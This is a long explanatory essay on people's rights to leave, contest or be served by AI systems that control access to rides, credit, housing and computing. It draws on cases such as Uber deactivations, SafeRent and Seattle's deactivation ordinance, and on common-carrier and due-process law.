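# User exit rights when an AI system controls access to a critical resource

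## What an exit right is and when the question arises

An exit right is a right to leave or refuse an AI intermediary without losing the resource it controls. An AI intermediary is an AI system, together with the firm or agency that runs it, that decides who gets a resource and on what terms. Exit rights matter most for critical resources, meaning things whose prolonged loss would seriously harm a person: transport, income, credit, housing and, for some people, computing power. Lawyers, economists and AI researchers have worked on parts of the problem, mostly under other names.

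An exit right is only as good as its fallback, which is the person's other route to the resource. A fallback is unconditional if the person can claim it regardless of the AI system's assessment of them. Exclusion, the reverse of exit, occurs when the AI intermediary refuses or removes a person who wanted to stay.

### Four exclusions

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber EUR 824,990,000 for suspending or closing drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings with no human involvement. CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, points out in its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) that a driver with a blocked account can no longer carry passengers or earn. Uber disputes part of this. According to a news report on Euronext, the company said that its fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent removal.

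In the smaller credit case, a Hamburg finance company used algorithms to reject several credit card applications from people with good credit standing, then failed to explain the decisions properly when they asked why. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) reports that the city's data protection commissioner fined the company EUR 492,000 for this failure, though such a fine does not provide applicants with the credit they were refused.

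The best-documented housing case is that of Mary Louis, who applied for an apartment in Massachusetts in 2021 and learned by email that a "third-party service" had turned her down. The service was SafeRent, which scores rental applicants. The complaint against the company, which the consumer-law group NCLC (2022) published, attributes the refusal solely to her score, and the score to debts unrelated to renting. It adds that a housing voucher covered about 69% of her rent. Bedayn (2024), in *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case*, reports that Louis sent references from two landlords showing she had paid on time or early for 16 years. The management company replied that it took no appeals and could not override the screening. SafeRent argued in court that it only supplied a score and that landlords made the decision. The judge let claims against the company go ahead,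 and SafeRent later settled without admitting fault. The landlord's agent and the software company each attributed the decision to the other side, which is a good reason to define an AI intermediary as the system plus whoever runs it.

In a recent example involving computing power, a developer named Noah posted on November 28, 2026 that Google had banned his account while he was trying to use Antigravity, its AI coding tool. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and blamed its anti-hijacking systems. Google added that misuse of its AI tools disables only the tool concerned, and only after a warning. *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (Hale, 2026) describes a similar case in which Railway, which hosts other companies' software, blamed a major outage on Google Cloud wrongly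 suspending its account. That error may have had nothing to do with AI, but it illustrates how many people one suspension can affect.

### Refusing the system, changing provider, getting shut out

People use "opting out" for several situations that need different remedies.

Someone may want the loan or the benefit payment but object to a machine judging them, or be unable to use the machine. Colorado once required unemployment claimants to verify their identity by smartphone, and many people without one lost access to benefits. The White House used this example in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. These claimants needed a human alternative, a channel available on request in which a person decides from the start. Without such a channel, refusing the technology means giving up whatever it gives access to. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*,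 calls such choices false. Her example is a person who gives up a smartphone to protect their data and loses touch with their community.

A dissatisfied customer may have no objection to AI and just want a better or cheaper provider. Being able to speak to a human by phone does little for this person. They need a rival worth moving to and portability, which is the ability to take their data, history or software with them.

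The provider may also shut a person out, as in all four cases above. Neither of the other remedies fits this situation well. A right to request a human decision in advance comes too late for a driver who has already lost his account. Portability can even harm a driver with a fraud flag on his record, since he would rather leave the record behind. Rules written for people who choose to leave therefore tend to miss those who were shut out, even though they have the most to lose.

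In all three situations, the value of leaving depends on what is available elsewhere. Louis was free to walk away from SafeRent in the sense that nobody forced her to apply, but she had already given notice on her old home and was looking after her granddaughter. Her fallback was a place her son eventually found through Facebook Marketplace, which cost $200 more and was in a less desirable area. A Google user who leaves can lose Gmail, Photos, Drive and access to every outside service they sign into with the same account. If a critical resource stays with the provider, users who exercise a right to leave have to go without it.

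### Hirschman's exit and voice

The standard terms, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. It argues that people who see a firm, a school or a state getting worse can respond in two basic ways. They can leave (exit), or they can complain and try to change it (voice). People who leave show the organisation that something is wrong, while people who complain can explain what it is.

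Exit and voice interact, sometimes with harmful effects. In Hirschman's example of a declining public school, the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools. These parents could also have said exactly where the school was failing, and their departure gives it little financial reason to improve because public money keeps arriving. Families who cannot afford to move end up worse off than before. The same could happen with an AI intermediary if the users best able to challenge it are also the ones who can most easily leave.

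Hirschman generally expected people to protest less when it was easier to leave, though he later accepted that exit and protest can reinforce each other. In East Germany in 1989, for example, mass emigration set off demonstrations by those who wanted to stay. When OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model, some users campaigned to get it back, which fits Hirschman's original expectation quite well. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) explains the campaign in his terms, as protest by people who could not leave. ChatGPT was too central to these users' work and study for them to quit, and those who thought of the model as a companion did not believe the companion could exist on another company's platform. The study recommends archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of the relationship over to a new model.

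Exclusion does not fit this scheme well. Hirschman's unhappy customers still have something the organisation wants, and their complaints carry some force because they might leave. An excluded person cannot threaten to leave, because the provider has already decided to do without them. Louis used her voice about as well as anyone could, with 16 years of evidence, and got a form reply. Noah got a public admission of error and a promise of easier account recovery, but only after his post had gone viral and Elon Musk and the head of Epic Games had weighed in, attention that most people who lose an account cannot count on.

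### A ladder of guarantees

If neither leaving nor complaining protects an excluded person, the protection has to come from some guarantee. The main candidates can be ranked roughly from least to most demanding for the provider.

| Guarantee | What the person can demand | How they can still end up without the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | An explanation of the decision | The decision stands |
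| Human review | Reconsideration by a person with power to change the decision | The reviewer agrees with the system |
| Human alternative | A decision by a person from the start | That person says no |
| Another provider | Freedom to go elsewhere, with data and history | No rival exists, or the rivals also refuse |
| Minimum service | A basic amount of the resource, whatever the score | Only if the provider breaks the rule |

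The steps are not cumulative. A provider could owe everyone a minimum service and never explain a single decision.

The right to be given reasons has the firmest legal basis. Scholars argued for six years over whether the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, created a right to an explanation, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a legal survey. The EU's Court of Justice clarified some of what the right requires in February 2025. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision, but that provision will not apply until December 2027. Even a good explanation may not be enough to challenge a decision. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who is told that her credit history is too short and her debts too high for her income. She knows why the lender refused her but has no access to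 the evidence she would need to show that the lender was wrong.

Human review addresses that gap for people the law covers. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such decisions, the affected person can generally ask for human intervention and contest the result. But the article has exceptions, and *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that its application is debatable when a decision is largely, rather than solely, automated. A company may therefore escape the rule by putting a person somewhere in the process. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is more permissive. As *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains, it allows most fully automated decisions by default and relies on safeguards: information, a chance to make representations,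 human intervention and a way to contest the decision. Critics of the Act expect it to encourage token human involvement.

People often confuse human review with the human alternative. *The right to human decision* distinguishes the two from each other and from a third proposal, which is to bar machines from certain decisions altogether. That third proposal restricts providers whether or not the affected person wants it to, so it does not belong on the ladder. The human alternative is usually qualified, as in the White House blueprint, which offers it "where appropriate".

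Access to another provider depends on the market. It fails when there is no rival or when rejections are correlated, meaning that many providers refuse the same person because they rely on the same or similar models or data.

All five guarantees are conditional in that any law has to specify which providers and decisions it covers. Four of them also let someone refuse a person after assessing them or their score. Only the minimum service rules out such refusals, and this is the condition that matters to an excluded person.

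### One city, one dispatcher

To illustrate the differences, suppose a single AI dispatcher handles 80% of all rides in the invented city of Calder. It matches riders with drivers, sets fares, scores both sides for fraud and safety, and removes anyone whose score falls too low. Two small taxi firms carry the remaining 20%, and one of them buys its fraud scores from the same company that supplies the dispatcher's. The city also has buses, which stop running at 11 p.m.

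The dispatcher has removed three people. Gwen, a rider who needs dialysis three times a week, lost her account over disputed fares for rides her grandson had ordered on her phone. Farid drove full time until the system flagged his detours around roadworks as an attempt to inflate fares. The system correctly removed Colin for assaulting a driver.

Being given reasons would help Gwen and Farid understand what had happened, and a competent human review would probably restore access for both. Competition helps Gwen more than Farid, because she needs only one taxi firm willing to take her, while he needs a steady flow of passengers. Only a fifth of the city's trade is outside the dispatcher, and he would have to share it with the taxi drivers already there and every other driver the dispatcher has removed. Colin is the hard case for a minimum service, because no review should clear him, but he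 too may need to get to a hospital at two in the morning, and somebody would have to drive him.

People disagree about what the dispatcher owes. One tradition would treat it as a common carrier, a business that the law requires to serve everyone on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Advocates of fair procedure would let it remove people if it gives notice and reasons and hears their side. Others would give everyone in Calder the right to have a human decide, or would focus on competition and portability so that losing one account matters less. Some AI researchers would rather build the system to keep people's options open from the start, for instance by using empowerment, a mathematical measure of how far a person's actions can bring about different outcomes. There is also a serious case, which Colin's victim would probably find persuasive, for leaving the dispatcher free to refuse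 people.

Part of this disagreement is about values, but much of it depends on three questions that evidence can help answer. Does refusal by one AI system leave people with nowhere else to go, or would the second taxi firm take Gwen? Do fallbacks restore access in practice within the two or three days a dialysis patient can wait? How unconditional can a guarantee be, given that someone has to pay for Colin's ride and someone has to sit in the front seat?

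## A duty to serve everyone, as common carriers have

The oldest remedy for someone in Gwen's position is to require the dispatcher to serve her. From the Middle Ages onwards, English judges required ferrymen and innkeepers to accept all customers, and American law later put similar duties on railways, telegraphs and telephones. A common carrier can refuse someone only for a good reason, and a court can decide whether the reason is good enough. Under such a duty, the dispatcher would have to justify removing Gwen, and she would no longer have to find a law it broke by doing so.

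The case for this duty is strongest where customers have neither the time nor the power to bargain. Ray explains in *Off the Rails* that courts justified the early rules by pointing to how vulnerable travellers and shippers were, and how easily innkeepers and carriers could exploit them. A traveller who reached an inn after dark could not shop around, and neither can Gwen on a dialysis morning. She would not have to prove malice or bias. Whether a fraud model's error or a manager's spite led to the refusal, the company would have to serve her unless it had a proper ground for refusing. Some scholars want to extend this kind of regulation well beyond transport. *From Private Bads to Public Goods* argues for treating Facebook, Google and Amazon as essential infrastructure and regulating them as public utilities.

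### From ferries to telephones

The first reported common-carrier case involved a ferryman in 1348, according to a 2026 Ohio Court of Appeals ruling on Google. *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the ruling at length. Sitaraman's *Deplatforming*, a history of how American law has handled exclusion from essential services, includes gristmills and blacksmiths among the early businesses with a duty to serve. It also cites a theory that the duty arose from labour shortages after the Black Death. In 1683 an English court compared a carrier who refused goods to an innkeeper who refused a guest or a smith who would not shoe a traveller's horse, all of whom could be sued.

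Judges extended the duty to new technologies by analogy. Ricks and Sitaraman's *What Centuries of Common Law Can Teach Us About Regulating Social Media* describes a Kentucky court that classed a telephone company as a common carrier five years after the telephone's invention. Legislatures then took over much of this work. Congress regulated the railways in 1887 and extended federal regulation to telegraph and telephone companies in 1910 and 1934.

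### Holding out and monopoly

Lawyers have defended the duty on two main grounds, and the choice between them affects who would have to carry Gwen.

One ground for this duty is that the business holds itself out to the public, meaning that it offers its services to everyone. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought that an innkeeper who hung out a sign had made an implied promise to take in travellers. The duty doesn't depend on the size of the business, so Calder's two small taxi firms would owe Gwen a ride just as the dispatcher does. This is the nearest the doctrine comes to guaranteeing her a fallback. However, the firm that uses the same fraud-score supplier as the dispatcher might well refuse her for the same reason.

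The other ground is monopoly. In a natural monopoly, one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could, so customers may have no other supplier. The leading case is *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a state law capping what Chicago warehouses could charge to store grain. The Court rejected the argument that the cap violated the owners' constitutional right to due process, and held that owners who put their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept some public control over it. On this ground, the dispatcher might owe Gwen a duty that the small firms do not.

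Ray thinks *Munn* distorted the doctrine. In his view, there were two separate categories before *Munn*. Businesses in the first held themselves out to the public and carried people or goods. Those in the second had accepted a government favour, such as a legal monopoly, public money or the power to take private land for their networks, and owed service to everyone in return. Ray would drop market power as a test. The dispatcher's 80% share would then be irrelevant, but an exclusive permit would matter a good deal if Calder had given one to a driverless taxi company.

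The holding-out test seems better suited to exit rights because it places the duty on every firm that serves the public. Someone whom one firm has good reason to refuse then still has other routes to the resource. If the duty covered only the dominant firm, no other firm would have to serve that person.

### Is a ride-hailing company a carrier?

Under Ohio common law, a common carrier is one that transports people or property for hire as a regular business and holds itself out as ready to serve the public indifferently.

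A ride-hailing company's obvious defence is that it carries nobody itself and only introduces riders to independent drivers. SafeRent made a similar argument about landlords. The defence would be rather weak in Calder, where the dispatcher picks the driver and sets the fare. A court could still accept it, and a legislature could settle the question either way.

Driverless taxis make that defence much harder. If a company operates the vehicle itself, it can't claim that an independent driver provides the ride, and it is moving passengers for money much as a stagecoach firm did. A fleet operator could perhaps argue that it only supplies vehicles to another company's app, but one of the two companies is still carrying the passenger, so the duty might fall on the app company instead.

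The holding-out requirement has been harder to apply to technology companies. A federal appeals court found that social media platforms are not common carriers, partly because users must accept terms of service. Ricks and Sitaraman reply that carriers have long had terms of service too. A railway depot, Western Union and AT&T all removed people for breaking their rules, and courts upheld the removals without concluding that the companies had no duty to serve. A taxi app that anyone with a phone can download looks open to the public in the ordinary sense, but an invitation-only trial of driverless cars does not. A service confined to the city centre is not being offered to people in the suburbs.

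The classification matters to riders because, according to Ray, anyone a common carrier wrongly refuses can sue under the common law, with no need for a special statute. Gwen could bring her own case rather than wait for a regulator to act.

### What a carrier owes

The first duty, to serve, may not require a company to adapt its service to a particular customer. Sitaraman finds little on this question in the old cases and notes that such requirements have come mostly from disability and civil-rights laws. This is a real limitation for driverless taxis. If Gwen needs an arm to lean on between her door and the car, a driverless taxi company could accept her booking and still not get her to dialysis.

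The duty also does less for Farid, who wants to earn money through the dispatcher rather than buy a ride from it. In the closest old case, from 1835, a steamboat company refused passage to a carriage operator who planned to sell rides to the other passengers. Justice Joseph Story said that the company could exclude people who would not follow its reasonable regulations.

A carrier must also charge reasonable rates, or it could exclude people by setting prices they cannot pay. The standard for reasonable rates has changed. de Streel (2026), in *EU Big Tech Laws*, cites research by Sitaraman and Ricks showing that before about 1850 the law mainly stopped carriers from charging some customers more than the standard price. Judges later began to object to special discounts as well. If Calder's dispatcher triples every fare during a storm, it treats riders equally, but the fares may still be unreasonable.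 If it charges Gwen extra because her travel history shows that she cannot skip the trip, it has probably broken the rules on both equal treatment and reasonable rates.

The ban on undue discrimination allows differences that have a good justification, such as a higher fare for a longer journey. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 prohibited "undue or unreasonable" preferences by railways. But people can consider unjust treatment reasonable. Sitaraman lists racial discrimination among the social rules that carriers once enforced when they excluded people. A modern statute would need to name the forbidden grounds for discrimination, because a general ban on "unreasonable" treatment might not exclude them.

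Finally, some carriers could not withdraw service without permission. At the height of federal railway regulation in the United States, a company needed the regulator's consent to close a line to a city. Lawyers call this an exit restriction, meaning a limit on the provider's exit, not the user's. Such a rule would protect people who were never individually refused service, such as the residents of a suburb that the dispatcher stops serving. However, Sitaraman points out that exit restrictions generally came with exclusive franchises or limits on new competitors. A driverless taxi company might also stay out of a poor suburb altogether if it knew that it could never leave.

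### When a carrier could say no

Sitaraman reviews the history of inns, the post, telephones, transport, energy and banking, and concludes that American law has required a reasonable ground for exclusion, recognising neither an absolute duty to serve nor an absolute right to exclude.

Lack of capacity is the simplest ground for refusing service. An English court said in 1701 that an innkeeper had to receive guests until the house was full. The dispatcher could likewise refuse Gwen a ride on New Year's Eve because it had no cars left, but not while empty cars were waiting nearby.

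Carriers could also refuse people who did not pay, but courts worried about abuse and restricted telephone companies' power to disconnect customers during billing disputes. In 1978 the Utah Supreme Court also barred a company from cutting off a home line over an unpaid business bill. Under the first limit, the dispatcher would have trouble treating Gwen as a simple non-payer, because she disputes her fares. The Utah ruling suggests that Google users banned over a problem with one service need not lose all the others.

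The most relevant ground for refusing Colin service is danger. In 1837 a court held that an innkeeper could turn away a stagecoach driver with a record of "frequent altercations" without waiting for another fight. Carriers have sometimes had a duty to refuse dangerous people, because courts could find them negligent for accepting a passenger who was likely to injure others. The classic doctrine therefore gives Colin no right to an ordinary ride, and the dispatcher might be liable if it sent him another driver.

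A carrier may not always be entitled to ban a person entirely. Sitaraman distinguishes between banning conduct and banning an individual. An inn could exclude a drunk traveller until he sobered up, but could exclude a known thief altogether. In 1897 a federal court in Kentucky allowed the Post Office to block fraudulent mail but would not let it cut a man off from the mail completely without due process. The court stressed that the Post Office had a legal monopoly and that people depended on it in business and civic life. A similar approach might let Colin use driverless cars while barring him from cars with drivers. That would protect drivers, but not other passengers or the staff who deal with the car if something goes wrong.

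The old cases are less clear about refusing service based on predictions of a customer's behaviour, which is where AI intermediaries most need guidance. Story thought that a steamboat's operator could refuse a "known or suspected thief" because of what the man would probably do on board. Yet in 1945 a New York court said that a telephone company could not refuse service on mere suspicion that a customer would use the line for illegitimate purposes. Bruce Wyman concluded in his 1911 treatise that being disagreeable, unmannerly or guilty of slight misbehaviour did not justify exclusion. By that standard, a rider with a low rating because drivers find her rude would have had a decent case against being excluded.

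A fraud score may rest on a person's own record, on their resemblance to other people who committed fraud, or on both. Story's reasoning concerned a suspected thief with a reputation of his own, so it gives a company some support for refusing a rider after repeated false refund claims, but much less for refusing one who merely shares a neighbourhood and a type of phone with people who made such claims. An AI intermediary's refusal would be hard to defend as reasonable if its operator could not tell a court which of these the score relied on.

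Judges also cared about how a company disconnected a customer. In 1909 the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the disconnection of a man who kept interrupting his neighbours' calls on a shared line, but only after noting that the company had warned him and given him a chance to stop. Such procedural protections belong to a separate tradition with its own defenders.

American law comes closest to guaranteeing service unconditionally when the service is electricity. Some states prohibit companies from shutting off heating power in winter, because people could freeze to death. Sitaraman says that transport and communications do not receive such strong protection because losing them is unlikely to kill anyone. Most riders would survive losing a ride, but it could kill Gwen. A sensible rule would depend on what the person needs the ride for as well as which industry provides it.

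Sitaraman also finds that the large technology platforms already exclude users on grounds very close to the traditional ones. If so, making them common carriers might reinstate fewer people than supporters hope. The main gain would be that someone outside the company could check whether the stated ground was true.

### Ohio's case against Google

Ohio has provided the clearest recent test of whether courts will extend the duty to a dominant technology company without a new statute. In June 2021 the state sued to have Google Search declared a common carrier, alleging that Google favoured its own business in search results. A judge let the case proceed in 2022, a decision that the Ohio Attorney General's *AG Yost Gets First-Of-Its-Kind Court Decision in Google Lawsuit* (2022) welcomed as the first of its kind. But the trial court ruled for Google in August 2025, and the Court of Appeals agreed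 on June 8, 2026.

Google failed both parts of Ohio's test. The appeals judges held that Google creates its search results pages, whereas a carrier delivers other people's property unaltered. They also found carrier law a poor fit because it traditionally governs how price relates to service, and users pay nothing to search. Ohio had stressed Google's market power and relied on *Munn*, but the judges answered that *Munn* allows legislatures to regulate such businesses and does not authorise courts to declare new kinds of common carrier. They added that forcing Google to rank results differently would raise free-speech problems.

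Before the ruling, Ricks and Sitaraman had answered the "carries nothing" argument by noting that wharves, inns and financial exchanges did not carry anything either. This shows that the duty to serve has extended beyond transport, but it does not quite show that Google is a carrier. The common law treated inns as a separate category, and Ray gives them a separate test. An Ohio court that requires actual transport can accept the history and still rule for Google.

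The decision does little to weaken the case for regulating taxis. A taxi company moves people, charges a fare that a court can review, and expresses very little by driving someone to hospital. But the court's reasoning makes it much harder to apply carrier law to other AI intermediaries. SafeRent's score, like a results page, is a new product that the company makes from data, and SafeRent sells it to landlords without carrying anything for the tenant. Lenders present a different problem. Carriers may refuse people who will not pay, and credit models try to predict whether an applicant will pay, so this exception could leave lenders with little duty to serve.

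At a hearing in April, the presiding judge wondered whether a win for Ohio could open ChatGPT and Gemini to regulation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ohio’s Bid to Regulate Google Faces State Appeals Court Pushback* (2026). Chatbot answers look even more like the company's own product than search results do, so a common-law claim about their content would probably fail in Ohio for the same reasons, and neutrality rules for AI models would need some other legal basis.

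### Is there one law of common carriage?

Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, argues more generally that there is no coherent body of common-carrier law to apply. He studies American telecommunications since the Civil War and finds that legislators wrote separate rules for telegraphs, telephones, radio, cable television and internet access, each for its own time and technology. He also argues that people who invoke "common carriage" confuse three issues: which firms are carriers, what those firms must do, and what limits free speech places on the rules. Reid thinks that calling a firm a carrier is usually "little more than a declaration of an intent to regulate" it. Yoo (2024), in *What’s in a Name?*, similarly suspects that advocates of restricting social media companies want to rely on the doctrine's long history and avoid the harder analysis of free speech.

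Ray agrees that the modern law is confused but says that his two tracks would restore order. Ricks and Sitaraman see less need for a single test, since judges have always extended the duty by comparing new businesses with old ones. But these defenders disagree about social media platforms, the most prominent modern example. Ray says that they are not common carriers, while Ricks and Sitaraman say that they are, and this disagreement helps Reid's case.

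Reid's objection has less force for transport, because he is writing about companies that handle speech, and much of the difficulty he describes comes from that. Nearly every version of the doctrine covers a business that offers to carry the public for money. But Reid is right that calling a business a common carrier does not settle what it must do. If Calder's council declared the dispatcher a common carrier, it would still have to decide whether a fraud score is a good enough reason to refuse someone, and whether the company may stop serving a suburb.

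De Streel summarises an earlier review by Yoo, which found that carrier rules succeed when the product is standardised, the connections are simple, the technology is stable, the network already exists, and demand and market shares are predictable. A taxi ride across town is fairly standard, and booking one is simple. But driverless taxi technology is less stable and the network is less complete, which is a reason to be careful with detailed rules on fares and coverage, but a weaker reason to let companies refuse passengers without justification.

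### How far Europe has gone

The EU has no common-carrier doctrine. Its nearest equivalent is a duty under competition law for dominant firms to deal with others. The EU's Court of Justice has made this duty easier to invoke when a firm built its platform for outsiders to use. The EU has also passed two laws for large online platforms, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. De Streel compares them with traditional utility regulation by looking for four features: rules on market structure, access without discrimination, a basic service for everyone, and protection against risks to consumers and society.

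De Streel finds the closest match in the rules on access. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to open parts of their systems to other businesses and treat them fairly, in some cases on the "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms used in telecoms regulation. The Digital Services Act adds consumer protections and requires very large platforms to assess the risks they create. Neither law forces companies to split up. The laws only partly establish a universal basic service. Users can choose a feed that does not rely on profiling, and de Streel thinks that the two laws combined with the GDPR may oblige companies to offer a free version that respects privacy. He concludes that the EU may be unintentionally developing a form of utility regulation.

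Calder's residents would get little from the Digital Markets Act. De Streel lists seven companies and 23 services that are subject to it, and none is a ride-hailing app, a lender or a tenant-screening firm. The Act's access rules also mainly help businesses that want to reach customers through a platform or compete with it. These rules could help a rival taxi app get onto Gwen's phone, but they would not require it to pick her up.

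## Fair procedure before a platform removes someone

Supporters of fair procedure would let Calder's dispatcher remove Gwen, Farid or Colin, but only after it told them what they had supposedly done, showed them the evidence and let them respond to a person who could change the decision. On this view, people have a right not to lose their place on a platform through a mistake they could have corrected, but they have no right to the place itself. Farid can point to the roadworks on a map, and Gwen can explain who ordered the rides on her phone, but the dispatcher removed them both without this information.

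A fair procedure requirement is less demanding than a carrier's duty to serve in one respect, because the company mostly keeps its own standards. But it means more paperwork, because the company has to investigate every removal, including those it could easily have defended in court.

### Welfare hearings and electricity bills

In the United States, the idea comes from the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. The best-known case is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City let welfare recipients object in writing before it stopped their payments, but gave them a full hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court held that the hearing had to come first. Justice William Brennan reasoned that stopping aid during a dispute could take from an eligible person "the very means by which to live while he waits". The city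 had to give notice and reasons, let recipients speak in person and question witnesses against them, and have an impartial official decide based on the evidence.

Justice Hugo Black predicted in his dissent that a government that could not stop payments quickly would investigate applicants for longer before paying them anything. He thought the hearing would therefore protect people already receiving welfare but harm those still waiting for it. A taxi app might likewise screen new drivers more harshly if removing bad ones became slow.

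The Court retreated six years later. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after a state agency reviewed his medical file and decided that he could work. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the Court ruled that his hearing could wait until after the payments stopped, and it set out three things to weigh:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
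- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

Economists tend to read this test as saying that an extra safeguard is worth having if *r* × *L* > *C*, where *r* is the reduction in the chance of an error, *L* is the person's loss from an error and *C* is the burden of providing the safeguard. The inequality is a fair summary of how the test usually works, although the Court did not write a formula and said that financial cost alone should not settle the question.

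The size of *L* depends heavily on the person's fallback. The Court rated Eldridge's loss lower than a welfare recipient's because disability benefits do not depend on need, because he would get back pay if he won, and because his family could apply for welfare if they became poor enough. The fallback the majority assumed had not worked for Eldridge. Brennan, now dissenting, pointed out that the family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

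The case closest to Gwen's is *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978). Willie and Mary Craft moved into a former duplex that still had two sets of meters, and the city utility billed them twice. It cut off their service five times in about a year. Mary Craft took time off work to try to resolve the bills, without success. The Supreme Court ruled that, before disconnecting customers, the utility had to tell them how to dispute a bill and let them meet an employee with the power to correct it. The Court did not require anything like a trial. Someone with the authority to review Gwen's account could probably settle her disputed fares in one short meeting too.

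That ruling is of limited use against platforms, partly because the Crafts' right to a meeting depended on Tennessee law. The state already barred utilities from disconnecting people without cause, which gave the family a claim to service that counted as property. If a company may drop customers whenever it likes, they have no such claim for a hearing to protect. Fair procedure therefore requires at least some of a carrier's duty to serve.

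The second limit is that the city owned the Memphis utility. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the Court had refused to apply the Due Process Clause to a privately owned electricity company, even though the state regulated it heavily and it may have had a monopoly. Calder's dispatcher and Uber are also private, so drivers and couriers need another source for a right to a hearing, usually a statute.

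### What Seattle requires

Seattle has written the most detailed of these statutes. Its council passed an ordinance on deactivation (the suspension or closure of a worker's account) in August 2023, and it took effect on January 1, 2025. It covers couriers and some other app-based workers. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' complaint form, *Deactivation Compliant*, workers qualify if they did at least a quarter of their recent work in the city or the incident behind the removal happened there.

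A company must give its workers a written policy that is clear enough for them to know what counts as a violation and how to avoid one. The policy must also be "reasonably related" to the company's "safe and efficient operations". The ordinance lists eight kinds of policy that fail this test, reproduced in the appendix to the Ninth Circuit's *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026). A company may not remove people because of:

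- when they are available or how many hours they work
- which offers, or how many, they accept or reject
- cancelling a job for good cause
- contacting the company
- average customer ratings alone
- what they say about pay or working conditions
- asserting their legal rights
- a background check, consumer report or driving record, unless it shows egregious misconduct or another law requires the removal

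Most of these rules protect a courier's freedom to turn down work or complain. The rule on ratings targets algorithms most directly, but it still lets a company use ratings together with something else, such as the comments customers leave with them.

Before removing a worker, a company in Seattle must also investigate fairly, show that the violation more likely than not occurred, apply its rules consistently and consider whether removal is proportionate, given the worker's record. It must give 14 days' notice, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *What Deactivation Rights can the Office of Labor Standards enforce?*. The office's template, *Notice of Deactivation* (2024), has blanks for the date, time and place of every incident, the length of the removal and what the worker can do to remedy it. Mary Louis, who was denied a Massachusetts apartment because of a tenant-screening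 score, received no explanation this detailed.

A worker then has 90 days to challenge the decision through the company's own process. The worker can sue once the company has given its first response or 14 days have passed, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. Until June 1, 2027, the city's inspectors can check only whether a company gave notice, handed over records and followed the required steps, not whether it had a good enough reason for the removal. Even so, by March 2026 the office had made companies rerun the process in over 20 cases and helped more than 30 workers get back onto the apps, according to its *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge*.

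There is a large exception for "egregious misconduct". A company that alleges it can remove the worker immediately and investigate afterwards, normally within 14 days. That makes sense for violence, but the definition also includes intentionally causing economic harm, so an accusation of fraud is enough. Uber's *Seattle deactivations policy* lists fraud and theft alongside stalking and robbery, and in cases of egregious misconduct Uber commits to giving notice only by the day of removal. Automated systems often screen for fraud, and it was one of the two grounds in the Dutch case against Uber. The couriers most likely to lose their accounts because of a model's mistake may therefore get no warning.

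None of this would help Farid, because the ordinance excludes ride-hailing drivers. A separate state law covers them in Washington. Many drivers elsewhere have no such protection and are still asking for it, as KIRO 7's *Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs* (2026) shows. Illinois passed a law on driver removals in August 2026. New York City's Local Law 52 would stop Uber and Lyft from removing drivers without formal notice or an investigation, but a judge has blocked it and unions are asking a federal appeals court to lift the block, according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*.

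### Uber's free-speech argument

Uber sued before the Seattle ordinance took effect, and the grocery delivery company Instacart joined the case. Uber complained that the law would force it to keep unsafe or unreliable couriers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Instacart Fail to Block Seattle Courier Deactivation Rules* (2025). On appeal, the companies challenged the duty to write a policy and the standard it has to meet, but not the ban on unwarranted removals. They argued that a written policy is speech and that Seattle was dictating its contents.

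A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument on March 4, 2026. Judge Richard Clifton wrote for the majority that the ordinance regulates conduct, because a company deciding whether a courier may go on working is carrying out a business agreement, not expressing a message. A ban on racial discrimination also forces employers to take down signs reading "White Applicants Only", but that does not make the ban a regulation of speech. Uber can still tell its couriers, next to the policy itself, that it disagrees with Seattle's rules.

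The majority added that the companies would lose even if a policy counted as speech, because it would be commercial speech, which gets less protection. The government can require a business to disclose facts about its service if the disclosure is uncontroversial, serves a substantial public interest and is not too burdensome. The judges thought a single webpage would satisfy the notice requirement.

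The companies also called the word "reasonable" too vague. All three judges disagreed. Courts routinely use the word, and the eight examples make it more precise. On ratings, the majority noted that a passenger can judge whether a driver is safe, while someone receiving a takeaway has little idea how the courier drove. This might explain why Seattle distrusts ratings for couriers. It also suggests that a city writing rules for Farid could justifiably give ratings more weight.

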